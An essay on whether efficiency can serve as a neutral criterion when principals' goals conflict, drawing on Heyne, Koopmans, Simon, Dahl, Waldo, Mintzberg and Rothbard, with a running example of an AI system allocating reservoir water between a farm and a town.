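# Whether efficiency can be a neutral criterion when principals' goals conflict

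## What does it mean to call something efficient?

Efficiency is a relation between what an activity achieves and what it uses up. A pump is efficient if it lifts a lot of water for little electricity, and a hospital is efficient if it cures many patients on its budget. A judgement of efficiency therefore depends on what counts as an achievement, and people who want incompatible things may not agree on that. Efficiency can still look like a standard they share, because hardly anyone is in favour of waste. Disagreement about what to count is an old problem in economics and philosophy, and it becomes practical when one optimiser, such as an AI system that allocates a shared resource, acts for several parties at once and its designers want a rule that favours none of them.

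"Efficient" comes from the Latin *efficere*, to produce or bring about. According to de Cózar-Escalante's encyclopedia entry *Efficiency*, nobody clearly separated efficiency from effectiveness until the second half of the nineteenth century, when engineers gave the term a technical meaning. They measured an engine's performance as the ratio of the useful work it delivered to the energy it took in. Economists borrowed the idea, partly through Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an engineer who turned to social science.

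Effectiveness now means reaching the goal. As Alexander (2009) points out in *The Concept of Efficiency*, one can often be effective by dumping resources into a problem, whereas efficiency means giving the task enough and no more. This ordinary sense of the word is means-end efficiency, which is getting the most of a stated goal from given resources or reaching the goal with the fewest resources. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, describes US Air Force planners who wanted the most security from a given stock of resources or, equivalently, a required level of security at the least cost.

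### Heyne's argument from physical ratios

The phrase "a stated goal" is important in that definition. The economist Paul Heyne, in the entry on efficiency at Econlib, an online library of economics, argued that efficiency cannot be defined by physical quantities alone, as output per unit of input.

He starts from the law that no process creates or destroys energy. The energy that goes into a machine comes out in some form, such as motion, heat or noise. If we count all of it, the ratio of output to input is one for every machine, so it cannot be used to rank them. By this measure, a rusty engine is as efficient as a new one.

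Engineers do rank engines, of course. They can do so because they leave part of the output out of the count: the engineer who calls one machine more efficient than another is comparing only the useful work. And "useful" is an evaluative word. Work is useful if somebody has a use for it, which is a fact about that person's purposes as much as about the machine. So the engineer's ratio already contains a valuation. Heyne concludes that terms like "technical efficiency" are meaningless, and that anyone who talks of efficiency owes an answer to two further questions: whose valuations count, and how much weight does each get? (His own answer is money, the bids of those willing and able to pay.)

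A power station's efficiency can depend heavily on which output counts as "useful". *CHP Benefits*, a page by the United States Environmental Protection Agency, puts the average efficiency of American fossil-fuelled power plants at 36 percent. For every 100 units of energy in the fuel, 36 leave as electricity and 64 go into the atmosphere as heat. All 100 units still exist, but the plant's owners have no use for the 64 released as heat. Combined heat and power (CHP) plants capture some of this heat and pipe it to buildings or factories, and they typically reach 65 to 80 percent efficiency.

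Part of that gain comes from equipment that captures heat, and part comes from counting the heat as useful output. A CHP plant that turns 100 units of fuel into 36 units of electricity and 40 units of hot water for nearby houses would be 76 percent efficient in January. In a hot July, when nobody wants the hot water, the same plant run in exactly the same way would be 36 percent efficient.

Regulators have had to define in law what counts as useful. *Useful Heat* (Edwards 2016), a guide for British operators of plants that produce both heat and electricity, quotes the European definition, under which heat is useful if it satisfies an economically justifiable demand. That demand must not exceed people's needs for heating or cooling, and some other source would otherwise have to meet it at market conditions. When a plant has two useful products, measuring its efficiency also requires deciding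 how much weight to give each. The usual measure adds the electricity to the heat and divides by the fuel, so a unit of energy in warm water counts as much as a unit of electricity, even though electricity has many more uses. The EPA advises readers to select the measure carefully and interpret the results with caution.

A physicist could object that Heyne's argument relies on the first law of thermodynamics, that energy is conserved, but leaves out the second. Alexander explains that, under the second law, some energy becomes irrecoverable in every conversion. This gives engineers a theoretical limit, independent of anyone's opinion, against which to grade a machine. One engineering dictionary she cites defines efficiency this way, as performance relative to theoretical performance.

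I think the objection has some force against the word "meaningless" but leaves the argument standing.

 

The objection counts against the word "meaningless" more than against the argument. The limit is on work, and a person has to decide that work, rather than heat, is what counts. An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, which its owner wants but a power station discards as waste. Still, once someone has decided what counts, 36 percent is a measurement like any other. Wight (2017) similarly argues in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency* that values drive the choice of a goal, after which determining what is efficient can be a scientific matter. Whether this is enough to make efficiency neutral, as the political scientist Herbert Simon held, is a separate question.

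The same practice can be efficient for one goal and inefficient for another. Wight mentions laws that make truck drivers take rest breaks. These lower the miles driven per hour of labour, so a haulier who counts only miles will call them inefficient. Someone who wants freight delivered without deaths on the road may consider the same breaks an efficient way to achieve that. In *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off*, Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2012) make a related complaint about health policy, where experts often speak of trading equity against efficiency. They argue that efficiency is not one of the things a health system produces, so it cannot be traded for equity. In their view, the real choice is between larger total health gains and a fairer distribution of them, and the usual phrase tacitly treats the first as the only goal. They add that workers and managers may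 want different outputs from the same factory, and so disagree about how efficient it is.

### More of everything for less of everything

If one option yields more of every valued output than another and uses less of every valued input, it seems more efficient whatever anyone wants.

When one option is ahead on every count, nobody has to add unlike things together to see that it is better. Frank Knight, an economist who opposed the idea that technicians should run industry, thought such addition impossible without values. *Quotation of the Day 3722* (DBx, 2021) reprints a passage from *The Ethics of Competition* (Knight, 1923) in which he says that as soon as there is more than one kind of good, we must measure the quantity of goods in units of value. If the experts in each field were left to divide resources, the military men would spend everything on the army and navy, while the doctors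 would spend it all on health. An option that is ahead on every count avoids this disagreement because the soldier and the doctor both get more.

Koopmans gave the idea its exact form. He describes each option as a list of flows, one for each good, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones. A feasible list *x* is efficient if there is no other feasible list *y* such that

*yᵢ* ≥ *xᵢ* for every good *i*, and *yⱼ* > *xⱼ* for at least one good *j*.

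Inputs are counted as negative numbers, so using less of one makes its number larger (−90 is more than −100). Suppose a field can be irrigated in two ways. Layout A yields 10 tonnes of wheat and 5 of beans from 90 units of water, and layout B yields 9 tonnes of wheat and 5 of beans from 100 units. A beats B at any prices for wheat, beans and water, provided that no price is negative and that wheat or water has a positive price.

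The test still needs a list of what people value. To define efficiency, Koopmans must first sort goods into three classes. Final goods are those people desire for consumption or for delivery elsewhere; primary goods flow in from nature or from outside, up to some limit; and intermediate goods are those nobody wants for their own sake. He notes that the sorting may differ from one application to another, and it affects which outcomes count as efficient. An hour off work could be counted as idle labour, for example, but Koopmans counts leisure as an output. He also rules out a surplus of primary goods "because we have no use for the surplus", a reason based on what people want rather than on how production works.

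Suppose that layout B needs more water because its ditches leak, and that the leak keeps a marsh wet. If the marsh is not on the list, A wins as before. If it is on the list, neither layout beats the other, even though the physical facts are the same. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) makes the general point that each noun and adjective in the phrase "best use of scarce resources" needs further definition, and that the definitions have to vary with the case.

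This requirement is much less demanding than the one Heyne's engineer faces with a plant that makes both heat and electricity. The list has to include the valued things and whether more or less of each is better, but not how much wheat a bean is worth. People with very different tastes can often agree on such a list.

### Principals and the Pareto frontier

The same comparison works with people's goals in place of goods. An agent, such as a lawyer, a fund manager or an AI system, chooses and acts for one or more principals, which may be people, companies or states. To compare outcomes from a principal's point of view, economists use utility, a number that represents how well an outcome serves that principal's goals. Each principal has a separate scale, so one principal's 7 and another's 7 need not stand for equal benefits.

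A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. This is Koopmans's test with each party's utility in place of the flow of each good. Van Staveren observes in the handbook chapter *Efficiency* that the criterion ignores who would lose from a change and by how much. A change that causes even a small loss to one party is not a Pareto improvement. Someone must also still decide which parties to include.

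Parties can conflict for more than one reason. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2026) criticizes reformers for overlooking two facts, that resources are scarce and that different adults have different, often conflicting ends. Scarcity alone produces rival claims, in which parties want the same resource but do not mind each other's success as such. In Heyne's example, a florist and a restaurateur both want the corner lot at Fifth and Main. The florist has nothing against restaurants, and a second vacant lot would end the dispute.

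Two parties have opposed goals when whatever serves one better serves the other worse. Heyne's entry also includes a case close to this, though he uses it to show what private ownership can do. In the 1930s a small group bought a mountain in Pennsylvania where hunters had been shooting hawks as vermin, and made it a sanctuary. Insofar as the hunters wanted the hawks dead and the buyers wanted them alive, every surviving hawk was a failure for the hunters, so a second mountain would not have resolved the conflict.

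### A farm, a town and four plans

Suppose a farm and a town share a reservoir and have both put an AI system in charge of scheduling its water. The AI is the agent, and the farm and the town are its principals. The AI can choose from four plans, and each principal has given every plan a utility from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Farm's utility | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 7 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 9 |
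| S (loses water to leaks) | 4 | 4 |

Q is better than S for both principals, scoring 7 against 4 for the farm and 5 against 4 for the town. Moving from S to Q is therefore a Pareto improvement, and S is not Pareto efficient. Any switch among P, Q and R helps one principal and hurts the other. In a switch from P to Q, the farm loses 3 points on its scale and the town gains 5 on its own; from Q to R, the farm loses 5 and the town gains 4. S is not better for both principals than any of these three plans, so P, Q and R make up the Pareto frontier.

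The result does not depend on the units. If the town multiplied all its scores by a hundred, Q would still beat S and the frontier would still be P, Q and R. A plan on the frontier is not necessarily better than S for everyone. P is Pareto efficient and S is not, but moving from S to P would lower the town's score from 4 to 0.

The farm and the town have rival claims to the water. The farm wants water for its crops and does not care whether the town's taps run, so a wet spring could help them both, as repairing the leaks does. But with the water supply fixed and S discarded, any switch between the remaining plans helps one principal and hurts the other, just as it would if their goals were opposed. By means-end efficiency, P is the best plan for the farm's goal and R is the best for the town's. Can efficiency give an agent that serves both any reason to choose one of P, Q and R over the other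 two?

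## Is efficiency neutral once someone has fixed the goal?

An AI that schedules water just for the farm only has to pick the plan with the highest score in one column of the table. Someone else has already decided whether crops matter more than tap water, so choosing the best plan looks like a question of fact.

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947; fourth edition 1997), Herbert Simon made the best-known case that efficiency is neutral once someone has fixed the goal. In his scheme, politics sets the ends, and the administrator finds the means that achieve the most with the available resources.

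### Simon's criterion

Simon began by attacking a looser use of the word "efficiency". In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he examined the accepted principles of his field, including the principle that specialisation increases efficiency. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* illustrates the trouble with nurses. A health authority could assign each nurse a district, where she treats every patient, or a disease, which she treats everywhere. Both are forms of specialisation. Telling the authority to specialise in whichever way is more efficient doesn't help, because the authority wanted to know which way that was.

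Under Simon's own criterion, an administrator making a particular choice should pick, from the options that the given resources allow, the option *a* with the highest *G*(*a*), where *G*(*a*) is the amount of the organisation's goal that *a* achieves. The rule is the same whatever the goal is.

Suppose a council gives its fire chief a million dollars and asks for fewer deaths. A new fire station would prevent four deaths a year, and free smoke alarms would prevent seven for the same money. By Simon's criterion, the chief should buy the alarms. She would get this answer even if she thought the money should have gone to schools, and so would an opposition councillor who checked her figures. If the council had asked for less damage to property, the station might have been the better choice, since an alarm wakes people up but doesn't put out the fire.

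This argument depends on separating facts from values. Simon had attended logic courses taught by Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist (Dubnick 2018, *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*). The logical positivists held that a statement has scientific meaning only if observation can test it. Observation can test whether alarms prevent more deaths than a station, but not whether lives matter more than property. Simon wrote that science "is interested in sentences only with regard to their verification".

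Simon thought that real decisions involve values as well as facts. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, traces this view to a paper Simon wrote as an undergraduate on how the city of Milwaukee divided scarce funds between competing aims. Simon realised that the choice of values determined what the facts meant for the decision. He later analysed individual premises rather than whole decisions. The fire chief's decision has one value premise, that she should prevent as many deaths as possible, and several factual premises about costs and deaths. People who reject the value premise can still check the factual ones.

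### Dahl's objection

In *The Science of Public Administration* (1947), published the same year as Simon's book, the political scientist Robert Dahl objected to the way his colleagues treated efficiency. Luther Gulick, for example, had called it "axiom number one in the value scale of administration", but conceded that a democracy may need "highly inefficient" arrangements, such as citizen boards, because they educate people. Dahl asked how efficiency could be the ultimate test if it sometimes had to give way. He pointed out that the Nazi camps at Belsen and Dachau were "efficient" by one scale of values, and asked whose values rank efficiency highest.

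Simon's version can withstand this objection because it does not treat efficiency as the highest value. If a council wants educated citizens, education is part of the result, and citizen boards may be an efficient way to produce it. Calling the camps efficient for their commanders' purpose does not imply approval of them.

Dahl anticipated a defence like this. He imagined an administrative scientist who asks only what people wish to achieve and then names the best means, whether for a democracy or a dictatorship. He replied that ends are rarely clear and often disputed, especially in democracies. A fire chief, for example, is probably told to "protect the town from fire" rather than given a goal as precise as "fewer deaths", and the councillors who voted for that order may have meant different things by it. Somebody in the fire department then has to weigh lives against houses, which is a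 value judgement even if it is presented as a calculation of efficiency. Dahl suspected that much of the argument in his day about the powers of administrative tribunals was framed as a dispute about means but was mostly a disagreement about how far the state should regulate the economy.

Simon's book begins by arguing that people at every level of an organisation make decisions, long after someone has settled its general purpose, so he could not reply that politicians make all the value judgements. He could reply that each decision, whether the council's or the fire department's, has both factual and value premises. When the fire chief weighs lives against houses, she adds a value premise of her own, and she ought to write it down as one. Dahl similarly wanted students of administration to state their ends honestly, so that readers could see and dispute them.

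Dahl also denied that anyone can sharply separate ends from means, since means often determine ends. Suppose a town replaces its volunteer fire brigade with a professional service. The engines arrive sooner, but neighbours lose the habit of helping one another, and after twenty years few of them miss it. A defender of neutrality can include neighbourliness in *G*, but this helps only if somebody thought of it beforehand. Even then, residents' goals change over the twenty years, and the efficiency calculation cannot determine whether to use the earlier goals or the later ones.

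### The exchange between Simon and Waldo

Dwight Waldo, a political scientist at Berkeley, objected to the separation of fact and value itself. According to Dubnick, Waldo argued in *The Administrative State* (1948) that the study of administration is fundamentally normative. Waldo thought the separation existed more in logic than in real life, and he worried that people would turn a tool of analysis into a programme of action.

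Waldo (1952) put this more sharply four years later in *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration*, calling the belief that efficiency is value-neutral a major obstacle to democratic theory. He thought that holding this belief while building a science of administration around efficiency was nihilism, "so long as the prescription is actually followed". In a footnote, he argued that no decision is purely factual, because deciding means choosing between alternatives, which introduces values. He added that Simon had made outstanding contributions when he had freed himself from his own methodology.

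In the journal's next issue, Simon replied that he deserved condemnation rather than flattery if his conclusions did not follow from his premises. He complained that he could find no definitions of Waldo's key terms, and that the standard of rigour in political theory would not earn a pass in elementary logic. The passages Dubnick quotes are mostly about how Waldo wrote, and they do not answer the footnote.

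Simon's own analysis of premises contains a better answer. Choosing the alarms requires a value, but the council can supply it, and the chief's statement about which option prevents more deaths remains true for people who don't share that value. The charge of nihilism applies only to an administrator who acts on efficiency and cares about nothing else, because Waldo's own proviso is that someone actually follow the prescription.

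In his rejoinder in Simon, Drucker and Waldo (1952), *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration*, Waldo compared the positivists' facts and values to body and soul, distinct in essence but inseparable in life. He complained that positivists admit that values are everywhere and then refuse to discuss them as values. He also asked what makes an authority legitimate, a question that anyone arguing from "the council set this goal" to "the chief should pursue it" has to answer. The efficiency calculation is the same whether an elected council or a military junta set the goal, so it can't supply the reason to obey.

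### How Simon later qualified his view

Simon came to agree with part of this. In a 1983 passage that Spender quotes, Simon wrote that reasoning can begin only once its premises are in place, including values as well as facts. Any attempt to justify those premises by logic leads back to further premises that somebody has assumed. Waldo had described the same regress as an escalator that never arrives anywhere. Simon also softened his positivism and came to call himself a "logical empiricist", giving more weight to what people do in the world than to abstract models.

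Simon's argument that managers rarely find the best option matters more for the criterion of efficiency. He said they look until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. If the fire chief accepts the first scheme that prevents at least five deaths, her choice depends on the number five, which somebody picked, and on the order in which she looked at the schemes, and the council's goal doesn't determine either.

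But Simon never gave up the central claim. When he received an award named after Waldo in 1995, he said there had been "no real conflict" between them, only different views about which problem was most urgent. In the introduction to the fourth edition, he wrote that he wished to retract "essentially nothing" in the original text, though he wanted to fill gaps and change some emphases.

### Mintzberg on what people can measure

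The management scholar Henry Mintzberg had a more practical objection. In *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?* (Mintzberg 2014), he reports that Simon called efficiency a completely neutral concept, then asks readers what comes to mind when they hear that a restaurant is efficient. Most people think of fast service, and few think of the food. When they hear that a house is efficient, they think of energy consumption, although hardly anybody buys a house for that. He concludes that in practice efficiency means measurable efficiency, so it favours whatever people can measure best.

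Mintzberg (1982), in *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”*, had already listed three consequences:

- Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so efficiency often shrinks to economy. A government that cuts its schools budget can state the saving to the dollar, but Mintzberg doubts that anyone can adequately measure what a child learns in a classroom.
- Economic costs are usually easier to measure than social costs, so social costs tend to grow. A factory can look more efficient if its managers ignore the air it pollutes.
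- Economic benefits are usually easier to measure than social benefits, so organisations drift towards an "economic morality" that can amount to social immorality.

Simon's defenders can say that this is a complaint about careless measurement. The criterion is to choose the option with the largest result, not the largest *measured* result, and a careful official would estimate whatever she couldn't count. Mintzberg's evidence is also thin, since some word associations and a handful of anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs. Still, the mechanism is easy to believe. To compare options by a single score, an official has to put a number on each effect, and an effect without a number counts as zero. The fire chief can count deaths from old records, but she has no record of how much safer people feel with a station at the end of the road. Mintzberg does not expect a longer list of criteria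 to solve this, because the easily measured items would still have an advantage.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes an American health care algorithm that scored about 200 million people a year to help direct medical services to those at highest risk. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's future health costs rather than health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the system recommended extra resources for fewer of them. A model like this can predict costs accurately and still direct help to the wrong people.

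### The choices that come before optimising

In a later paper, Simon defined behaviour as substantively rational when it suits given goals within given conditions and constraints. An optimisation problem has the same structure. The software searches for the best value of some objective among the options that the constraints allow. As Laufer and colleagues point out, people have to make several choices before this search can begin:

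- **Objective:** what the score counts and, if there are several goals, how much weight each gets.
- **Decision variable:** what the decision-maker may change, which also involves an assumption about who is in control.
- **Constraints:** which options the modeller rules out, whether for lack of money or on ethical grounds.
- **Scope:** whose interests and which related decisions the model includes. A transit authority might reserve some lanes for shared cars first and set the tolls afterwards, although each decision changes the effects of the other.

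One of their cases is city transport. A city can contract private companies that maximise profit while providing a required level of access to poorer neighbourhoods. Or it can run a public service that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements involve money and access, but they differ in which is the objective and which is the constraint.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are ten buses. Each bus on a central route makes $300 a day and serves 100 people, and each bus on an outer route loses $200 a day and serves 400. The company's contract requires at least two buses on outer routes, and the public agency must not run at a loss.

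| Operator | Central buses | Outer buses | Daily profit | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company maximising profit | 8 | 2 | $2,000 | 1,600 |
| Agency maximising access | 4 | 6 | $0 | 2,800 |

Both timetables are optimal, and the same software could have found them. The company runs only the two outer buses that its contract requires, because each extra one would lower its profit. Laufer and colleagues note that when a value is treated as a constraint, the best solution tends to provide only the minimum required.

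They conclude that nobody should justify a decision just by calling it "optimal". If a modeller replaces "maximise" with "minimise", the software will find the worst plan and correctly report it as optimal for the new problem. Any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, given a suitable objective and a short enough list of options.

This doesn't make optimisation worse than other ways of deciding. A manager who relies on intuition also has goals and blind spots, and these are harder to inspect. Researchers could explain the bias in the health-care algorithm partly because they had access to its objective function. Publishing an objective is close to what Dahl asked of writers, which was to state their ends.

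### One goal at a time at the reservoir

In the water example, P is the best means to the farm's goal, and R is the best means to the town's.

The farmer and the mayor can each accept both of those statements. Whether P is best for the farm depends on the scores, which the mayor can check without wanting the farm to do well. To this extent, Simon was right that efficiency is neutral, but only if the scores are accurate and the list of plans is complete, as the critics' examples show. If nobody asked an engineer about drip irrigation, P is only the best of the four plans listed.

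Both statements are true, but adding "therefore do it" to each turns them into conflicting instructions, because the AI cannot run both P and R. Each instruction depends on a further premise about whose goal the AI ought to serve, the farm's in one case and the town's in the other. Even the leaky plan, S, gives the farm more than R does and the town more than P does, so each side can truthfully call it more efficient than the plan the other side prefers.

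If the operator tells the AI only to schedule the water efficiently, the instruction is as incomplete as the advice to the health authority about its nurses. The AI cannot rank P against R without a goal. If nobody supplies one, it has to assume one, and its choice will greatly affect how much water the farm and the town each get.

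## How can one party's efficiency be another party's loss?

The farm and the town want the same water, but both would want the leaks in plan S repaired. Some disputes lack even that common ground. People who want a project to fail have reason to hope it is run badly. The economist Murray Rothbard centered an attack on efficiency on this point in a short comment on a conference paper by another economist, Mario Rizzo.

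### Rizzo on efficient law

Rizzo criticized the claim, common among economists who studied law in the 1970s, that the common law (the body of rules judges build up case by case) is efficient. For accidents, the claim was that judges place liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, which keeps down the total cost of accidents and their prevention.

Rizzo (1979), in *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*, replied that efficiency exists only in relation to some goal. Suppose a court makes someone pay because it seems fair, although the other party could have prevented the accident for less. The ruling is inefficient if the only goal is low cost. But judges also respond to their society's views of fairness, and an economist who leaves fairness out has chosen the goal himself. If he includes every goal that influences the courts, the law can never be inefficient. "Of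 course, it is efficient", Rizzo wrote, but the claim isn't interesting because no ruling could contradict it.

He also showed that the verdict can depend on the point at which the economist begins the analysis. If a man carelessly sits on subway tracks and the driver of an approaching train fails to take reasonable steps to save him, the law holds the driver or his employer liable. Economists defended this rule on the grounds that, as the train approached, the driver could avoid the accident at the least cost. But if a careless truck driver lets oil spill into a street and a careless passer-by throws a lit cigarette into it, the law holds the truck driver liable, even though by then the passer-by could prevent the fire at the least cost.

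If the analysis starts earlier, the cheapest precautions are for the man to stay off the tracks and for the truck driver to look after his oil. The oil ruling then looks efficient and the subway ruling inefficient. An economist could defend both rulings by choosing a different starting time for each case.

### Rothbard's argument

Rothbard (1979), in *The Myth of Efficiency*, welcomed this criticism but thought that Rizzo conceded too much in calling the law efficient relative to certain goals. Naming a goal still leaves open whose goal it should be. His main argument can be set out in five steps:

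1. Efficiency means making the best use of means to reach a goal, so nobody can judge efficiency without a goal.
2. People have different goals, so somebody has to decide whose goals a law or policy will serve.
3. Some of these goals clash, and what one group regards as a valuable product, another group regards as a harm.
4. People who oppose a goal want others to pursue it as inefficiently as possible.
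5. Efficiency therefore cannot serve as the test of a good law or policy.

In one of Rothbard's two examples of clashing goals, some people want everybody to be equal and uniform, with the same living conditions and the same shapeless blue garment. They would consider a ministry that dressed the whole country in a month a great success, but people who don't want to be made uniform would prefer one too inefficient to deliver the garments.

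In the other example, some people want to enslave or kill an ethnic group they dislike. The persecutors would like an efficient administration, with accurate lists and punctual trains. A clerk who loses a page of a list may save the lives of the people named on it.

Rothbard blamed utilitarianism for economists' failure to notice such cases. He said utilitarians assume that everyone has the same ends, usually a higher standard of living, and that people therefore conflict only over means. An economist who accepts this can recommend policies and still think of himself as a technician who takes no moral position. This is unfair to many utilitarians, who know that people want different things and propose to count the satisfaction of all those wants. But that proposal is also a moral position, so an economist who relies on it is not a neutral technician either.

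### Who counts as a cost to whom

An economist might try to treat the persecution example as an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an activity brings to people outside it. Smoke from a factory that dirties a neighbour's washing is one example. Economists often recommend "internalising" an external cost, for example by making the factory's owner pay for the washing, so that the owner takes the damage into account.

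Rothbard argues that if the persecutors hate the sight of the minority, this recommendation would let an economist classify the minority as a "visual pollutant" that imposes a cost on everyone who dislikes them. The minority could then internalise this cost by paying those people enough to spare their lives. He asks whether anyone would call this solution value-free.

The example works because someone has to decide who has which rights before any externality can be internalised. If the minority have a right to live where they are, the persecutors have to put up with the sight of them, but if the persecutors have a right to a country without the minority, the minority have to buy permission to stay. The survivors could end up in the same houses either way, but making them pay to stay there is extortion.

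The difficulty also comes up in much milder cases. Rizzo discusses the economist Ronald Coase, who regarded such conflicts as reciprocal. If smoke from A's land soils B's laundry, A could stop the smoke or B could buy a clothes dryer, and an economist who looks only for the cheaper remedy doesn't need to know who caused the harm. Many people may accept this approach for laundry, but hardly anybody would accept it for persecution, because they hold a belief about rights that the calculation leaves out.

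### The reversal under opposed goals

The core of Rothbard's argument can be stated exactly. Suppose an agent can choose among several plans that all use the same resources. Write *F*(*x*) for the farm's utility from plan *x* and *T*(*x*) for the town's, and suppose that the town wants exactly what the farm does not:

*T*(*x*) = −*F*(*x*) for every plan *x*.

Then, for any two plans *x* and *y*,

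*F*(*x*) > *F*(*y*) if and only if *T*(*x*) < *T*(*y*).

When every plan uses the same resources, the more efficient plan for a goal is the one that achieves more of it. So if the town's utility falls whenever the farm's rises, ranking the plans by efficiency for the farm reverses the town's ranking, and the farm's best plan is the town's worst. The size of the fall doesn't matter, so the two utilities don't have to be exact negatives of each other.

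The town at the reservoir wants water and has nothing against the farm. But suppose voters elect a new council whose only goal is for the farm to go bankrupt so that the town can buy the land cheaply. The table lists this council's utilities alongside the earlier ones.

| Plan | Farm | Town that wants water | Town that wants the farm to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Q | 7 | 5 | −7 |
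| S (loses water to leaks) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| R | 2 | 9 | −2 |

The farm ranks the plans P, Q, S, R, and the hostile council ranks them R, S, Q, P.

The choice between Q and S shows most clearly how rival claims differ from opposed goals. A town that wants water prefers Q, as the farm does, but the hostile council prefers S, with its leaks. The council would try to block repairs to the pipes even if they were free.

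An AI that acts for both the farm and the council could always recommend the repair while the two have rival claims. But once their goals are opposed, any improvement in how skillfully the AI serves the farm makes the council worse off.

### Do opponents really want waste?

Rothbard's fourth step goes too far as he states it. An opponent wants less of the goal achieved, so waste helps them only if it reduces how much is achieved. Suppose the ministry of uniformity has three options, and the people who object to its garments also pay taxes.

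| Option | People dressed in blue | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Good factory | 900,000 | $10 million |
| Bad factory | 900,000 | $20 million |
| Very bad factory | 600,000 | $20 million |

An objector has no reason to prefer the bad factory to the good one, because he will have to wear blue either way and the bad factory costs him more. He may well prefer the very bad factory, because it leaves 300,000 people without the garment and he could be one of them. So his ranking of the factories is the exact reverse of the efficiency ranking only when the resources are fixed or he doesn't care about them.

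Rothbard could answer that ministries rarely return what they save. If the good factory left $10 million in the budget, the minister would probably use it to dress everyone else. When that is true, as it often is, the objector is right to fear efficiency. But that depends on how the minister would spend the money, which we can't infer from the factory's efficiency.

Inefficiency can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Dissidents want the secret police to fail, but a force with bad records may arrest their cousins by mistake, even though it may also miss some of the dissidents it is looking for.

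Completely opposed goals are also rarer than Rothbard's examples suggest. Two armies fighting over a city may both want its water to stay clean. The people who want everyone in blue and the people who don't may use the same hospital, and neither group gains if it wastes medicine. Efficiency can guide the choices in these conflicts that resemble the leaking pipes, even if it is useless for those where one side can gain only at the other's expense.

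Rothbard's conclusion that efficiency can never be a standard for judging public policy is too strong for his premises. He has shown that efficiency fails where goals conflict, but people whose goals conflict over clothing can still agree about medicine.

A defender of efficiency can reasonably reply that a law affects millions of people, and almost any law will leave somebody worse off. Even repairing a ditch may dry out a marsh that a birdwatcher loves. If a single opponent is enough to rule out efficiency as a guide, legislatures will rarely be able to use it. Economists usually respond by weighing the gains against the losses. Rothbard rejected this approach because he thought that costs exist only in each person's mind and cannot be added together.

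### Can even one person act efficiently?

Rothbard went further and claimed that even a person acting alone cannot be efficient, because choosing the best means requires perfect knowledge of technology, of what other people will do and of future natural events, which nobody has. He added that people learn as they act, which shows that they could have done better at the start.

This is a very demanding standard. Suppose a farmer must decide on Monday night whether to irrigate. Irrigation costs $20 and will save $100 worth of crops if Tuesday is dry, but it will save nothing if it rains. A reliable forecast gives a 90 percent chance of a dry day, so the expected gain from irrigating is

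0.9 × $100 − $20 = $70.

She irrigates, and it rains. With perfect knowledge she would not have irrigated and would have kept her $20. But most people would say that she made good use of what she knew, and would recommend the same choice the next time she had the same forecast. Her choice was efficient given the information she had.

Comparisons require even less knowledge. One can say that a sound pipe delivers more water than a leaky one by knowing about only those two pipes, whereas calling a plan the most efficient possible requires knowing about every alternative. Most practical judgements of efficiency are comparisons, and Rothbard's objection doesn't apply to them.

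The weaker standard has a drawback, though, because it makes efficiency depend on beliefs as well as goals. Suppose the farmer's brother distrusts the forecast and puts the chance of a dry day at 10 percent. On his figures, irrigating has an expected value of 0.1 × $100 − $20 = −$10, so he tells her not to. They disagree about what is efficient even though they want the same crop from the same field.

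Principals who disagree about the weather can keep records and find out whose predictions are better. In his chapter, Rizzo explains that this isn't always possible, because objective probabilities require events that repeat, such as the explosion of one bottle among millions from the same factory. The failure of a particular business changes what everybody knows, so nobody can run the experiment again. In cases like that, he argued, a probability is only a person's own degree of belief. So an agent may have to decide whose beliefs to use even when its principals agree on the goal.

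Rothbard also pointed out that people's goals change while they act, so there may be no fixed goal against which to judge the action. For short tasks, it helps to judge the action by the person's goals on a particular date. The farmer's irrigation was a good means to what she wanted on Monday, even if by Friday she has decided to sell the farm. Over decades, as with the town that gave up its volunteer fire brigade, someone has to choose which date's goals to use.

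### Austrian alternatives

Rothbard concluded that ethics must come before efficiency, and that in law the main ethical question is justice. He belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which emphasises uncertainty and the subjectivity of value. Others in the school agreed that economists could not add up social costs, but they wanted to keep a concept of efficiency, so they applied the word to something other than outcomes.

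Roy Cordato considers a society's rules efficient if they help people form and carry out their own plans, and he thinks clear private property rights and voluntary exchange do this best. A judge who follows this standard asks who owns what and whether anyone has interfered with it, and doesn't have to estimate anyone's costs.

Cordato's standard gives definite answers in Rothbard's two cases. It allows people who love uniformity to buy blue garments and live together in identical houses, but not to force anyone to join them. It forbids the persecutors' plan entirely, because the victims own themselves.

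Most readers will like these answers, but they come from rules of ownership that have to be justified first. Once conservationists had bought the mountain for the hawk sanctuary in Pennsylvania, their plan went ahead and the hunters' plan stopped. Under a rule that let anyone hunt on any mountain, the hunters' plan would have gone ahead instead. Each rule helps some people carry out their plans and prevents others from doing so. To call private property the efficient rule, Cordato has to treat plans that respect property as the ones that count, a goal the hunters might not share.

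Jesús Huerta de Soto proposed a different standard, dynamic efficiency. He thought economists paid too much attention to avoiding waste with known resources and methods, and that it matters more whether a society encourages people to discover new opportunities and coordinate their plans. A workshop that wastes half its steel while inventing a better engine may be dynamically efficient.

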